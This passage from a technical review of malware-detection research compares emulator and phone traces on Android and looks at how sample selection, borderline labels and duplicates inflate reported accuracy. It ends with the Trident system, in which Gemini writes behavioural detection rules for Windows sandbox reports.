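| Benign apps | 786 (64%) | 1,097 (90%) |

The clearest difference was that many apps never ran properly on the emulator. The difference in Android versions could affect which apps ran, since an app that needs Android 5.0 would work only on the phone, although the researchers say it has no effect because the features depend on the app. On the phone, only 480 of the benign apps ran when the team used a slow USB 1.0 link, because larger apps took too long to analyse.

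The apps that did run left similar traces on the phone and the emulator in many of the recorded features. The creation of a timer task was logged for about 67% of the malicious apps that ran on each device. The counts differ, at 813 on the phone and 633 on the emulator, because more of the malicious apps ran on the phone. For the signal that a phone has finished starting up, the shares are 55% on the phone and 53% on the emulator.

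The main exception was the function that loads native code, which is code compiled for a particular type of processor. The phone logged this function in 209 apps and the emulator in none, possibly because the emulator couldn't run such code. On the phone, it was one of the ten features that best separated malicious apps from benign ones, and the other nine were also in the emulator's top ten. A detector trained on the emulator's traces could therefore have learned most of the useful signs, but not the loading of native code.

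The team then trained separate detectors for each device on two thirds of the apps and tested them on the rest. The table gives the average F1 score over malicious and benign apps for the 1,713 apps that ran on both devices.

| Algorithm | Emulator | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.885 | 0.907 |
| Simple logistic | 0.887 | 0.902 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.890 | 0.916 |
| PART | 0.887 | 0.897 |
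| Random forest | 0.919 | 0.926 |

This table omits two other algorithms because their published phone scores are identical to emulator scores from another part of the study, apparently by mistake. The test set had about 565 apps, so the gaps in the table amount to 4 to 15 apps. The phone was a slightly better source of training data, but the team did not test an emulator-trained detector on traces from the phone.

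### Random taps and human testers

Monkey, the standard Android tool for automated input, sends random taps and swipes regardless of what is on the screen, so it is unlikely to get past a login page. It can also change the phone's settings. In Alzaylaee and colleagues' experiment, it sometimes switched on airplane mode, which cut the app off from the network, so their software had to check for airplane mode and switch it off.

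*DL-Droid* (Alzaylaee, Yerima and Sezer, 2019), by the same team, compared Monkey with DroidBot, which examines the current screen before choosing an action. The team ran 31,125 apps, including 11,505 malicious ones, on eight phones with Android 6.0. DroidBot triggered more behaviour in less time. With DroidBot, 4,899 malicious apps read the phone's identification number and 3,408 prepared to send data to a website in one common way. With Monkey, the counts were 4,269 and 2,526.

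Detection hardly improved with DroidBot. The best neural network had an F1 score of 0.963 with DroidBot and 0.959 with Monkey, and the team had tried 22 network designs for each, so such a small gap means little. When they added the permissions that each app requests, the best scores were 0.988 with DroidBot and 0.962 with Monkey. Most of this larger gap comes from a single network, since the second-best one with DroidBot scored 0.968. The team trained separate networks for each kind of input and used no emulator, so the experiment doesn't test transfer between devices.

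Onwuzurike and colleagues compared apps run by Monkey with apps run by people. They recruited 5,030 crowd workers, who operated a virtual phone through their web browsers. Each worker received four apps to explore freely. The team aimed to have at least three people try a typical app. Monkey ran each app on the same kind of virtual phone for five minutes, performing about ten actions per second. The team's detector, AuntieDroid, classified apps by the order in which they called different groups of functions.

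| Input | API calls triggered | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey | 20% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Crowd workers | 14% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Random input from Monkey triggered more code than human input, probably because Monkey performed more actions in the time available. With human input, the detector caught almost as much malware but raised more false alarms. These results don't show that Monkey is a good substitute for a phone's owner, because the crowd workers couldn't use the apps as they would at home. They had only a short time with unfamiliar apps, and the researchers had told them not to enter personal information.

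The team trained and tested a separate detector for each kind of input, so neither F1 score measures how well a detector trained on traces from Monkey's input would classify traces from a person's input.

### System calls on nine devices

Many researchers count how often an app makes each type of system call and use the counts as features. They usually record the calls on one device and assume the results apply to every other Android device. Guerra Manzanares (2022) calls this assumption the "postulate of cross-device consistency" in *Machine Learning-Based Detection and Characterization of Evolving Threats*.

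In *Differences in Android Behavior between Real Device and Emulator* (2019), Guerra-Manzanares, Bahsi and Nõmm compared how 110 malicious and 110 benign apps behaved on a Samsung phone and on an emulated Samsung phone of a different model, both running Android 8.0. Malicious and benign apps were easier to tell apart in the emulator's data than in the phone's.

Alzaylaee and colleagues found the opposite, but the two teams recorded different features and used different emulators. If emulator data does make the task easier, a developer who tests only on an emulator will overestimate how well the classifier works on phones. The finding applies to each source of data separately, not to transfer between them.

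Välbe measured the differences in more detail on two Samsung phones, one Xiaomi phone, and copies of each phone in both the Android Studio emulator and Genymotion, a commercial emulator. Eight malicious and eight benign apps ran for five minutes on each of the nine devices, once without further input and once with 50 random actions, while the tool strace logged their system calls.

Two traces of the same app counted as similar if they met two conditions:

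- The total numbers of system calls differed by no more than 25%.
- The sets of different system calls had a Jaccard index of at least 0.75.

Only 2 of 96 comparisons between a phone and its Genymotion copy met both conditions, and only 14 of 96 between a phone and its Android Studio copy did. The phones also differed from each other. The two Samsung phones produced similar traces for most of the malware, but the Xiaomi phone's traces often didn't match theirs. Benign apps were less consistent than the malware. *Same App Different Behaviors Uncovering Device specific Behaviors in Android Apps* (2024), a wider study of ordinary apps, also describes marked differences in how the same app behaves on different devices.

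Hardware probably explains much of this. The emulators imitated Intel processors, while the phones had ARM processors, and the two types handle system calls differently. Both Samsung phones also ran a 32-bit version of Android, while the Xiaomi phone ran a 64-bit version. Graphics caused some of the most extreme differences. The screen of one malicious app flickered on the Xiaomi phone and in Genymotion, and the longer it flickered, the more system calls the app made. In a detector that uses call counts, such a display fault could register as a difference in behaviour.

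The experiment probably overstates how much the device matters. Each comparison used a single run per device, so some of the differences may be variation that would also appear between two runs on the same phone. The tool also started recording after the app had launched, with a delay that varied and could reach a second or more. Välbe did not train a detector, so the similarity figures don't show how much accuracy a detector would lose if the device changed.

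In their 2022 benchmark covering nine real and virtual devices, Guerra-Manzanares and Välbe trained detectors on system calls from one device and tested them on system calls from another. The change of device had a "significant degenerative effect" on detection. Because this experiment measured transfer between devices, it supports the environment explanation more directly than the studies that retrained a detector for each device.

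The benchmark probably uses the recordings from Välbe's thesis, which Guerra-Manzanares supervised. If so, it covers only 16 apps, too few to predict the loss for a large and varied collection. The result may also be worse than it would be for DroidBox reports, which list events such as sending a text message or opening a file. These events depend less on the processor than system calls do.

### Mixing devices and years

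*KronoDroid* (Guerra-Manzanares, Bahsi and Nõmm, 2021) presents a larger dataset that lets researchers study devices and dates together. One part comes from an emulator and the other from a real phone. The dataset covers apps from 2008 to 2020 and includes counts of 288 system calls for each app, along with static features such as permissions.

| | Emulator | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious apps | 28,745 | 41,382 |
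| Malware families | 209 | 240 |
| Benign apps | 35,246 | 36,755 |

The phone part includes all the apps in the emulator part. The emulator part lacks 31% of the phone part's malicious apps but only 4% of its benign ones. Unless the extra apps are removed, a difference in scores between the two parts could reflect the different malware as well as the different devices.

In *Concept drift and cross-device behavior* (2022), Guerra-Manzanares, Luckner and Bahsi studied system calls recorded on emulators and real phones for apps from 2011 to 2018. They found significant differences between the two for individual apps and advise against mixing them in training and test sets. If a team records its older apps on an emulator and its newer apps on a phone, a detector trained on the older apps may do badly on the newer ones because the device changed, and the team could mistake this for concept drift.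 The advice rests on differences in the apps' traces, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much detection would fall after a move from emulator to phone.

They also got poor results over time with a widely used type of timestamp, and better results with a date stored inside the app. A study of drift can therefore go wrong by misdating the apps or by recording them on different devices.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in ML-Based Android Malware Detection*, Sabbah, Jarrar and colleagues (2025) also trained separate models for each device, seven on each part of KronoDroid. The table gives F1 scores for four of these models, from a random split that ignores the apps' dates.

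| Model | System calls, emulator | System calls, phone | Static features, emulator | Static features, phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Convolutional network | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Gated recurrent network | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

An app's static features are the same whichever device runs it, and the static scores differ by no more than 0.01 between the two parts. The different selection of apps therefore probably isn't the main reason for the larger gaps in the system-call scores. The phone data was somewhat easier for some models to classify, although the best scores were almost the same.

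Sabbah and colleagues also conclude that detectors trained on phone data resist drift better. Their evidence is a random forest that used static features, which are extracted without running the app, so the device can't be the cause. The extra apps in the phone part of the dataset are a more likely explanation. Phone data wasn't better for every task, since two of the three models that used system calls for family attribution were more accurate with emulator data.

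### Phones in everyday use

The phones in these experiments were all laboratory devices rather than phones in everyday use. Researchers removed other apps or reset the system between samples, and Välbe reinstalled Android after every malicious app. Such phones have real processors and working SIM cards, but they don't have the installed software of an ordinary owner's phone and aren't used in the same way. Tests on them can show how a detector's performance changes when it is moved from emulators to real phones, but may still miss part of the drop that occurs on customers' phones.

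Android research appears to have no large public counterpart to the Windows endpoint data. Collecting one would be difficult because few phone owners would accept either of two methods used in earlier studies. Välbe had to unlock full administrator access on each phone before strace could record system calls, and Alzaylaee and colleagues' software modifies each app so it logs its own function calls.

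Crowdroid, an early system, collected system calls through an app on users' phones, but Alzaylaee and colleagues note that its developers tested it on only two malicious programs, which they had written themselves. A useful dataset would need many more phones to capture enough real malware, since even the Windows endpoint data covered only 900 malicious programs.

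## The view that the choice of samples inflated reported accuracy

Some researchers argue that behavioural detectors were never as accurate in use as reported, even before any drift or change of environment, because the test collections were too easy. A few large malware families dominated the collections, and many samples were copies of each other. Researchers also often discarded files on which antivirus engines disagreed.

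The best evidence comes from Kaya and colleagues, who changed only the mix of malware in a sandbox test and saw the detection rate fall from 93% to 63%. The detector and sandbox stayed the same, so neither drift nor the environment can explain the fall. The evidence on duplicate samples is weaker because removing them lowers scores a lot in some experiments and hardly at all in others.

### Averages by sample and by family

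A detector's overall recall is an average over malware families, weighted by their size:

overall recall = *s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂ + …

Here *s* is a family's share of the malware in the test, and *r* is the share of that family the detector catches. For example, a hypothetical test might contain 1,000 malicious programs. Of these, 900 belong to one family, and the detector catches 98% of them. The other 100 are split evenly among ten small families, and the detector catches 40% of those.

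0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 40% = 92.2%

If every family counts equally, average recall across the 11 families is (98% + 10 × 40%) / 11, or 45.3%. If the small families grow to make up half of all malware, overall recall falls to 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 40% = 69%, even though the model is the same and no program behaves differently.

The average by sample is more useful if customers encounter the families in the same proportions as in the test. If the proportions are unknown or changing, the average by family is a better warning. It is also noisier, since a single program changes the recall of a ten-program family by ten percentage points.

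Real collections can be almost as lopsided as this example. The Drebin collection of Android malware has 5,560 samples from 179 families, according to *DAEMON* (2020), which describes a malware classifier of the same name. The four largest families account for 2,830 samples, just over half, while most families have fewer than ten. *DAEMON* followed earlier work in setting a minimum family size and tested its classifier only on the 24 families with 20 or more samples, so its score doesn't measure accuracy on the other 155.

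Hossain, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call Graphs*, show how far the two kinds of average can differ. They sorted Android apps into 26 classes, one benign and the rest types of malware, using graphs of which functions in an app call which others. Labeling every app benign gives 59.5% accuracy on their data, but a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes) of only 2.9%. A neural network called GraphSAGE reached 59.7% accuracy, so it had learned little more than to label apps benign. The best accuracy of any method was 77.1%, and the best macro-F1 was 18.8%.

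### Giving the sandbox test the endpoint mix

The malware that Kaya and colleagues collected from public sources differed greatly from the malware that reached the behavioural detector on real computers. The Virut family made up 10% of the malware in their sandbox training data, and Emotet made up 0.3%. The table shows each family's percentage of the malware in the two test sets.

| Family | Sandbox test set | Endpoint test set |
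|---|---|---|
| Generic malware | 4.8 | 23.8 |
| Chindo | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| Emotet | 0.5 | 7.6 |
| Khalesi | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Gepys | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Sivis | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Upatre | 3.8 | 0.8 |

Sivis and Upatre date from about 2013 and 2014. Variants were still spreading in 2018, but security vendors had had years to write signatures for them, which probably explains why so few reached the behavioural stage.

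The team then tested the same MalDy-style models on different selections of malware. The table gives the true positive rate, in percent, at a 1% false positive rate. The first row starts at 93.2% instead of the 95.0% reported earlier because these were the models with the best endpoint scores.

| Malware in the test | Trained and tested on HABO | Trained on HABO, tested on endpoints | Trained and tested on endpoints |
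|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 93.2 | 16.7 | 49.5 |
| Without generic malware | 95.6 | 18.6 | 56.8 |
| Generic malware only | 38.4 | 9.8 | 23.9 |
| Without borderline samples | 96.7 | 22.6 | 66.9 |
| Endpoint family mix | 63.2 | 16.7 | 49.5 |
| Endpoint family mix, without generic malware | 72.1 | 18.6 | 56.8 |

The detection rate in the first column falls 30 points, from 93.2% to 63.2%, for two reasons, which the formula for overall recall can roughly separate. If only the share of generic malware had changed, rising from 4.8% to 23.8%, the detection rate would be 0.238 × 38.4% + 0.762 × 95.6%, or about 82%. The larger share of generic malware therefore accounts for about 11 points. The other 19 come from the named families, because those common on endpoints are harder to recognise than those common in public collections, even in a sandbox.

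The 63.2% figure is approximate. Chindo makes up 9% of the endpoint malware but less than 0.05% of HABO's 31,000 malicious test samples, which is at most 15 programs. A resampled test set must either repeat those programs many times or leave the family out. Matching the mix of families also doesn't make the samples within each family comparable. An Emotet sample that got past a vendor's static checks may be harder to recognise than an ordinary Emotet sample from a public collection, so the true effect of selection could be larger.

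### Borderline samples

Many research teams discard files with only a few antivirus detections because they can't be sure of the label. Küchler and colleagues dropped files with one to four detections, and other teams have dropped those with fewer than 20 or even 40. Kaya and colleagues call a file borderline if between one and 19 engines flag it. In their endpoint test, 27.7% of the programs were borderline, compared with 15.9% in the sandbox test. A team that followed the usual practice would have discarded the borderline endpoint programs, even though the product had to classify them.

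Removing borderline samples raised the detection rate of the endpoint-trained models from 49.5% to 66.9%, but that of the sandbox-trained models on sandbox data only from 93.2% to 96.7%. Removing them therefore inflates a detector's reported performance most where the samples are hardest to classify.

Part of the gain may come from wrong labels, since a detector is marked wrong for correctly passing a harmless file that six engines flagged by mistake. For example, the endpoint training data contained 19 programs from the game platform Roblox, and six of them were labelled malware because more than five engines had flagged them. None of the 29 Roblox programs in the test data was labelled malware, but the endpoint-trained model gave them an average score of 40%, apparently because it had learned from the mislabelled ones. The rise from 49.5% to 66.9% therefore reflects both real difficulty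 and labelling errors, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

The voting threshold has a similar effect on Android. In *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors*, Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2022) tested eight published static detectors on the same apps and found that detection rates rose as they required more antivirus votes to count an app as malware. A stricter threshold leaves only the malware that most engines already detect, which a new detector tends to detect too.

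### Benign files that look malicious

Benign software also becomes harder to classify at the behavioural stage. Microsoft published 7.8% of the benign programs in the endpoint test, more than any other publisher, although one would expect a product to trust Microsoft's files without running them. Kaya and colleagues found that 98% of the Microsoft programs were updates for Windows Defender, Microsoft's own antivirus software, with names beginning `AM_Delta`. Like malware, these updates make sensitive changes to the computer. Other security products have flagged them by mistake, and a popular set of rules for the monitoring tool Sysmon has an exception for them.

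The endpoint-trained model gave the updates an average score of 37%, about two and a half times the average for benign traces. When the updates were the only benign programs in the test, the model's AUC fell from 87.5% to 62.6%. The sandbox test set contained only two updates.

Hard benign programs also lower the share of malware that a detector catches, because they raise the threshold. A 1% false-positive rate allows 81 false alarms among the endpoint test's roughly 8,100 benign programs, about 620 of which were Defender updates. If an eighth of those updates scored higher than a given malicious program, they would use up nearly the whole allowance. A few more false alarms would then push the threshold above that program's score, and the detector would miss it.

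### Many families and few

In *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) built a collection of 118,111 Windows programs in which no malware family could dominate. It includes 67,000 malicious programs, exactly 100 from each of 670 families, and 16,611 benign ones. The rest are malware for separate tests, with 18,000 samples from 1,500 rarer families and 16,500 samples of generic malware.

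The team ran each program for up to five minutes in a Windows 10 sandbox equipped to counter common evasion techniques. They then trained random forests on static features, dynamic features or both. For detection, they used equal numbers of malicious and benign programs.

| | Static | Dynamic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, F1 | 95.7% | 92.6% | 94.8% |
| Attribution, F1 | 84.8% | 70.4% | 86.5% |
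| Families detected without error | 36% | 69% | 67% |

Static features did better on average, but dynamic features detected nearly twice as many families perfectly. Behaviour evidently identifies some families very well and others badly, which an overall F1 score does not show.

Incomplete reports are one reason for the poor attribution scores. In more than half of the families, an average of 77% of the samples lacked some values for file, registry, service or process activity, usually because the program had shown no such activity in the sandbox. The more often a family's samples lacked these values, the less accurately the model attributed them to that family (correlation −0.43). For detection, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant, perhaps because a partial report can be enough to recognize a program as malicious but not to identify its family.

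Dambra and colleagues also increased the number of families from 70 to 670, with 80 samples per family. The attribution F1 fell from 90.6% to 84.8% for static features and from 75.1% to 65.7% for dynamic ones. Detection changed by less than 1.5 points, since it still involved only two classes.

Scores for attributing malware to families mean little without the number of families. MalDy's 95% on 15 Windows families and Dambra and colleagues' 70% on 670 could come from equally good methods. Dambra and colleagues suggest that an F1 of 0.89 on 600 families is probably a better result than 0.93 on 30.

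### Leaving whole families out

A random split puts samples of every large family in the training data. A stricter test leaves some families out of training, as Dambra and colleagues did with their 1,500 rarer families. They compared a balanced training set, with about 25 samples from each of the 670 families, to an unbalanced one modeled on MOTIF, an existing dataset in which 29% of the families have a single sample.

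Balanced training made almost no difference when the test had the same mix of families as the training data. The static detector's F1 was 95.7% with balanced training and 96.1% without. The table shows the percentage of malware from outside the 670 families that was classified correctly.

| Training set | Features | New families | Generic malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Static | 81.5 | 94.3 |
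| Balanced | Dynamic | 89.8 | 80.5 |
| Balanced | Both | 90.8 | 98.5 |
| Unbalanced | Static | 65.3 | 81.0 |
| Unbalanced | Dynamic | 85.5 | 32.8 |
| Unbalanced | Both | 63.7 | 75.8 |

An ordinary test therefore did not reveal a weakness that could lower a detector's score on new families by more than 25 points. Imbalance may not be the only cause, because the unbalanced training set contained only 4,821 malicious programs, against 16,611 benign ones. Those models had fewer examples of malware to learn from and were also more likely to label a doubtful file benign. Both outside collections contain only malware, so the table doesn't show how many false alarms each detector would raise.

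Training on more families also helped detectors recognise malware from new families. Static detectors trained on 70 families recognised 55.6% of this malware, and those trained on all 670 recognised 81.5%. With dynamic features, the figure rose from 83.1% to 89.8%. A model trained on only 10 or 20 families is therefore likely to do badly on other malware, even if it scores highly in the study's own test.

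Dambra and colleagues' results on generic malware seem to contradict those of Kaya and colleagues, whose sandbox-trained models detected only 38.4% of it. The choice of samples probably explains much of the difference. Dambra and colleagues used only generic samples flagged by at least 20 antivirus engines, which excluded those that engines disagreed about. Kaya and colleagues included any with more than five detections. If this explanation is right, the difficult samples are the ones engines disagree about, and lacking a family name does not by itself make malware hard to detect.

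Their main collection also consisted of relatively clear-cut samples. More than 93% of the malware samples had each been flagged by at least 20 engines, and the benign programs came from a moderated software archive and a clean Windows installation. The comparison between static and dynamic features might give a different result on the files that reach a behavioural detector, which have all passed a static check already.

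### Duplicate samples

Malware authors often repackage an app with a new name or icon and release it again. If one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data, a detector can classify the second correctly just by memorizing the first. *On Impact of Semantically Similar Apps in Android Malware Datasets* (2021) compared the instruction sequences of apps in the Drebin dataset and found that almost half were exact copies of others.

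A random split usually puts such copies in both the training and test sets. If half of the apps go into training, an app with *k* copies elsewhere in the collection has at least one of them in the training half with probability 1 − (1/2)ᵏ. That is 50% for one copy, 94% for four and 99.9% for ten. This may have raised the score of MalDy, which reached almost 100% on Drebin with a random split, although two runs of identical apps can still produce different reports.

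Hossain and colleagues measured the effect on two other Android collections. They treated apps as duplicates if their call graphs matched exactly on six properties, such as the number of functions and calls. About 40% of MalNet-Tiny and 41% of CICMalDroid were duplicates. When they removed the duplicates, macro-F1 fell for every classifier, by up to 18.5% of its earlier value. The filtered collections were also much smaller, so some of the drop could come from having less training data.

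Molina-Coronado and colleagues found smaller effects in malware detection. They removed apps that called the same system functions the same number of times, which reduced the malware samples from 4,800 to 2,588 but the benign apps only from 4,800 to 4,291. The table shows F1 scores for four of the eight detectors.

| Detector | Duplicates in training and test | Duplicates in test only | No duplicates |
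|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.955 | 0.949 | 0.933 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.923 | 0.932 | 0.913 |
| DroidDet | 0.925 | 0.937 | 0.926 |
| BasicBlocks | 0.857 | 0.922 | 0.904 |

Removing duplicates from the training data improved most of the detectors, presumably because the largest groups of copies no longer dominated what they learned. Removing duplicates from the test data as well then lowered the F1 of six of the eight detectors by 0.01 to 0.03. Even so, five of the eight ended with a higher F1 than they started with, so duplicates can't account for much of these detectors' reported accuracy.

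*The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) points out that earlier work on duplicates in this field had not isolated the copies shared between training and test data. These shared copies let a detector succeed by memorizing apps. Copies within the training data distort what the model learns, and copies within the test data give some apps too much weight, but neither kind reveals a test app's label during training.

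### Static detectors on other people's datasets

Sample selection can affect static detectors, which don't use a sandbox, as strongly as behavioural ones. In *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?*, Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues (2025) argue that academic benchmarks make complex malware detectors look more valuable than they are. Simple models perform well on the same benchmarks, even 1R, which classifies files by a single feature. The researchers also found dominant features that bias the results across datasets.

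In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) trained static detectors on two Windows collections, EMBER and BODMAS, and tested them on four others. All six collections describe files with the same features. The table gives the results for LightGBM, the best detector on the team's own test data.

| Test data | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
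|---|---|---|
| EMBER and BODMAS, held-back part | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| TRITIUM (malware in circulation in 2022) | 96.3% | 81.1% |
| INFERNO (tools for simulated attacks) | 86.5% | 81.9% |
| SOREL-20M (files from 2017 to 2019) | 35.5% | 14.8% |
| ERMDS (obfuscated files from 2022) | 9.4% | 3.0% |

The detector did almost as well on TRITIUM as on its own test files, even though TRITIUM is newer than all the training data. It missed nearly two thirds of the malware in SOREL-20M, which is from about the same period as the training data. Something about how people collected, labelled or processed the files must therefore matter more than their age, but Vieira and colleagues didn't test which difference was responsible.

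The mix of training data also had a large effect. Adding ERMDS left LightGBM's detection rate on its own test files almost unchanged, at 96.9%, but lowered its rate on SOREL-20M from 35.5% to 6.0%.

Results on the ERMDS collection also show how a high share of malware can inflate an F1 score. LightGBM had an F1 of 83.7% but an AUC of 55%, hardly better than guessing. About 72% of the files appear to be malicious, so a program that flagged every file would have an F1 of about 84%. The paper lists the malicious and benign counts the other way round, but LightGBM's F1 would then be impossible with that AUC.

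High scores are still common when the training and test files come from one source. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) cites a result from the EMBER2024 dataset, in which a LightGBM model trained on a year of files detected 94.48% of malware from the following twelve weeks at a 1% false-positive rate. The test files were newer than the training files, but the same people had collected both in the same way.

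### One malicious file in a thousand

The proportion of malware in a test doesn't affect the TPR at 1% FPR, so it can't explain the fall from about 95% to 17%. It does affect precision, the share of flagged files that are actually malicious. If one file in 1,000 is malicious, a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% has a precision of about 9%, compared with 99% if half the files are malicious.

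In general, if *p* is the share of files that are malicious:

precision = *p* × TPR / ( *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR )

The false-positive rate in this example would have to be about 0.095% for half of the alarms to be correct, and about 0.011% for 90% of them to be correct. Detectors with similar detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate can differ widely at such low rates. One of Vieira and colleagues' models detected 97.1% of the TRITIUM malware at a 1% false-positive rate but only 65.9% at 0.1%, while LightGBM detected 96.3% and 81.1% at the same two rates.

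The share of malware that reaches a behavioural detector isn't necessarily one in 1,000, since the earlier checks remove both malicious and benign files. Because of those checks, a product can also perform well overall even if its behavioural detector has a low detection rate. Kaya and colleagues give the example of static checks that stop 95% of malware and a behavioural detector that stops 80% of the rest, for a total of 99%. If the behavioural detector caught only 17% of the rest, the total would still be almost 96%, but the product would let through about four times as much malware.

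### The shortage of benign reports

Researchers need a great many benign programs to measure a false-positive rate of 0.011%, because that rate corresponds to less than one false alarm among the 8,100 benign programs in the endpoint test. Behavioural reports are much scarcer for benign software than for malware, and the public Avast-CTU collection of sandbox reports contains none for benign software.

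Malware is overrepresented in sandbox data partly because people send suspicious files to sandboxes and have little reason to send ordinary ones. Kaya and colleagues also found that the companies that contribute reports to VirusTotal are more inclined to share those on malware. The study's training data from VirusTotal's own sandbox covered 34,500 malicious programs but only 7,800 benign ones.

Copyright and licences may also discourage people from sharing benign programs, which are often commercial products. BODMAS describes 77,142 benign files, but its creators release only the files' static features, as *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) notes, so nobody else can run those programs in a sandbox to produce the missing reports. Molina-Coronado and colleagues list the Android collections Drebin, Android Genome and AMD as containing only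 malware.

Researchers often combine malware from one source with benign programs from another, and a model can learn to tell the sources apart. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) tested this effect on Android apps. In the first dataset, the benign apps came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores. In the second, both came from Google's store. Recall was more than 10% lower on the second dataset for one set of features and more than 15% lower for another. Accuracy hardly changed, because benign apps greatly outnumbered malware in both datasets.

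### The reply that researchers have no better samples

Researchers who use public collections can answer that they have little choice. To record traces on real computers, a team needs monitoring software and permission from many users. Antivirus companies have both, but universities usually don't. Even with endpoint traces, Kaya and colleagues could find fewer than 10% of the program files in public sources, so they couldn't test static and behavioural detectors together on the same programs.

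Balanced collections are hard to build even from public malware. Dambra and colleagues wanted 1,000 families with 100 samples each. On 82 days, they monitored VirusTotal's stream of new reports, which totaled more than 44 million, but found only 780 families with enough samples. They then lost 110 of those families because some programs did nothing in the sandbox or couldn't be processed. Antivirus labels also changed while they worked, moving 9.7% of the collected samples to a different family within a couple of months.

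The reply is a good defence of the researchers, but their scores don't apply to endpoints. A result from a public collection can still be a fair estimate for a different job, such as sorting everything that arrives at a company's sandbox, where old and well-known families are common. It misleads readers who take it as the detection rate for files that have already passed several other checks.

Some of the problems are also easy to fix without endpoint data. A team can report recall for each family, keep borderline samples in the test set and remove copies of training samples from it. It can also reweight its results, since overall recall can be calculated from the recall on each family and an estimate of that family's share in use. Kaya and colleagues offer family labels and dates for the training programs in their endpoint data, so other researchers can estimate those shares without access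 to the traces. These estimates would describe one vendor's customers in early 2018, and current ones would have to come from an antivirus company.

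## Whether behaviour goes out of date more slowly than code

Malware authors can repack a program in seconds, but changing what it does takes more work. So a detector trained on behaviour might stay accurate for longer than one trained on static features.

Two studies from May 2026 have conflicting results. On Windows, detection rules based on sandbox reports performed steadily for a year while a static detector got worse. On Android, detectors trained on reports of apps from 2013 were worse than static detectors at telling later malware from benign apps. Both studies took their reports from VirusTotal. The Windows result is probably due more to the language model that wrote the rules than to behaviour itself, because ordinary classifiers trained on the same Windows reports also got worse over time.

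### Rules written by a language model

The Windows study, *Trident*, describes a detector of the same name. Its designers used the BODMAS dataset, whose malware comes from a security company's database and dates from August 2019 to September 2020 (Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues, *BODMAS*, 2021). They downloaded VirusTotal's reports on 50,090 malicious and 40,803 benign programs from the dataset. The reports came from seven sandboxes, including HABO, and the designers deleted any field that contained a verdict or came from static analysis.

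They first asked Gemini 3 Pro, a large language model from Google, to judge 1,000 reports directly. It recognised 96.2% of the malware but flagged 8.8% of the benign programs, including one partly because it changed the computer's internet proxy settings. When the team had Gemini write a rule for this behaviour, the rule matched 158 of 7,006 benign programs, so the behaviour was too common to be good evidence of malware.

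Trident therefore has Gemini write rules in advance, which the team can test before use. For each of 4,307 malicious programs from the first month, Gemini picked out the behaviours that distinguished it from benign software and wrote a filter for each behaviour. The filter below, an invented example, looks for an executable file in the user's AppData folder that starts at login, like the copy that invoice.exe made of itself.

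```
[.data[]?.attributes?.registry_keys_set[]?
  | select((.key   | test("CurrentVersion.*Run"))
       and (.value | test("AppData.*exe")))]
```

Some ordinary chat programs start the same way, so this rule would probably fail the next step. The team kept a rule only if it matched the malware it came from and none of the 7,006 benign programs. Each rule also had to be valid code, finish within five minutes and produce errors on fewer than 10% of files. Of 13,998 rules, 8,648 passed.

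Many of the surviving rules describe the same behaviour, because Gemini wrote them from one report at a time. Counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence, so the team grouped rules with similar names. This produced 704 groups and left 1,692 single rules, each of which counts as its own group. A program that matches no rule counts as benign, and one that matches more than six groups counts as malware. If a program matches one to six groups, Gemini classifies it from its report.

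The full system adds a static model made of many decision trees. The static model, the rules and Gemini each have one vote. If the rules give no verdict and the other two disagree, the static model's score breaks the tie. The program is then classed as malicious if the score is at least 0.5 and Gemini flagged it, or at least 0.99 if Gemini classed it as benign.

Suppose invoice.exe matches four groups of rules, Gemini classifies it as malicious and the static model scores it 0.7. The static model's normal threshold for flagging a file is 0.983, so its vote is "benign", but the tie-break makes the final verdict "malicious". The tie-break decided only 1.2% of cases. To save money, the system queries Gemini only when the static model and the rules disagree.

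### Twelve months on Windows

The team trained every model on programs from September 2019 or earlier and tested it, without retraining, on programs from each of the next twelve months, although they also used the first of those months to choose settings. The table gives averages over the year, in percent.

| Detector | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | 93.6 | 96.6 | 0.10 |
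| Rules alone | 94.2 | 96.4 | 1.60 |
| Rules with Gemini | 93.6 | 96.6 | 0.24 |
| Trident (all three votes) | 96.4 | 98.2 | 0.03 |

The static model and the rules with Gemini have identical average recall and F1, but these averages, like the area-under-time score, don't show when the errors happened. For the first eight months, the static model's F1 was one or two points higher than that of the rules. It then dropped sharply, ending at about 91%, while the rules stayed fairly steady. Trident's F1 was about 97.5% at both the start and the end of the year, and Trident protected against drift about as well as retraining the static model every month.

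Most of the programs that the rules missed had nearly empty reports. Some had crashed, and others had probably detected the sandbox. The static model can classify a program without running it, which helps explain why the two methods together did better than either alone.

### Known and new families

According to the *Trident* team, the rules stayed steady partly because new malware families often reuse the techniques of older ones. The table shows the percentage of malware that each method missed in six of the twelve months. "Known" families are those in the training data.

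| Month | Share of malware from new families | Static, known | Static, new | Rules, known | Rules, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 50.3 | 5.4 | 24.1 |
| January 2020 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 34.4 | 6.1 | 14.1 |
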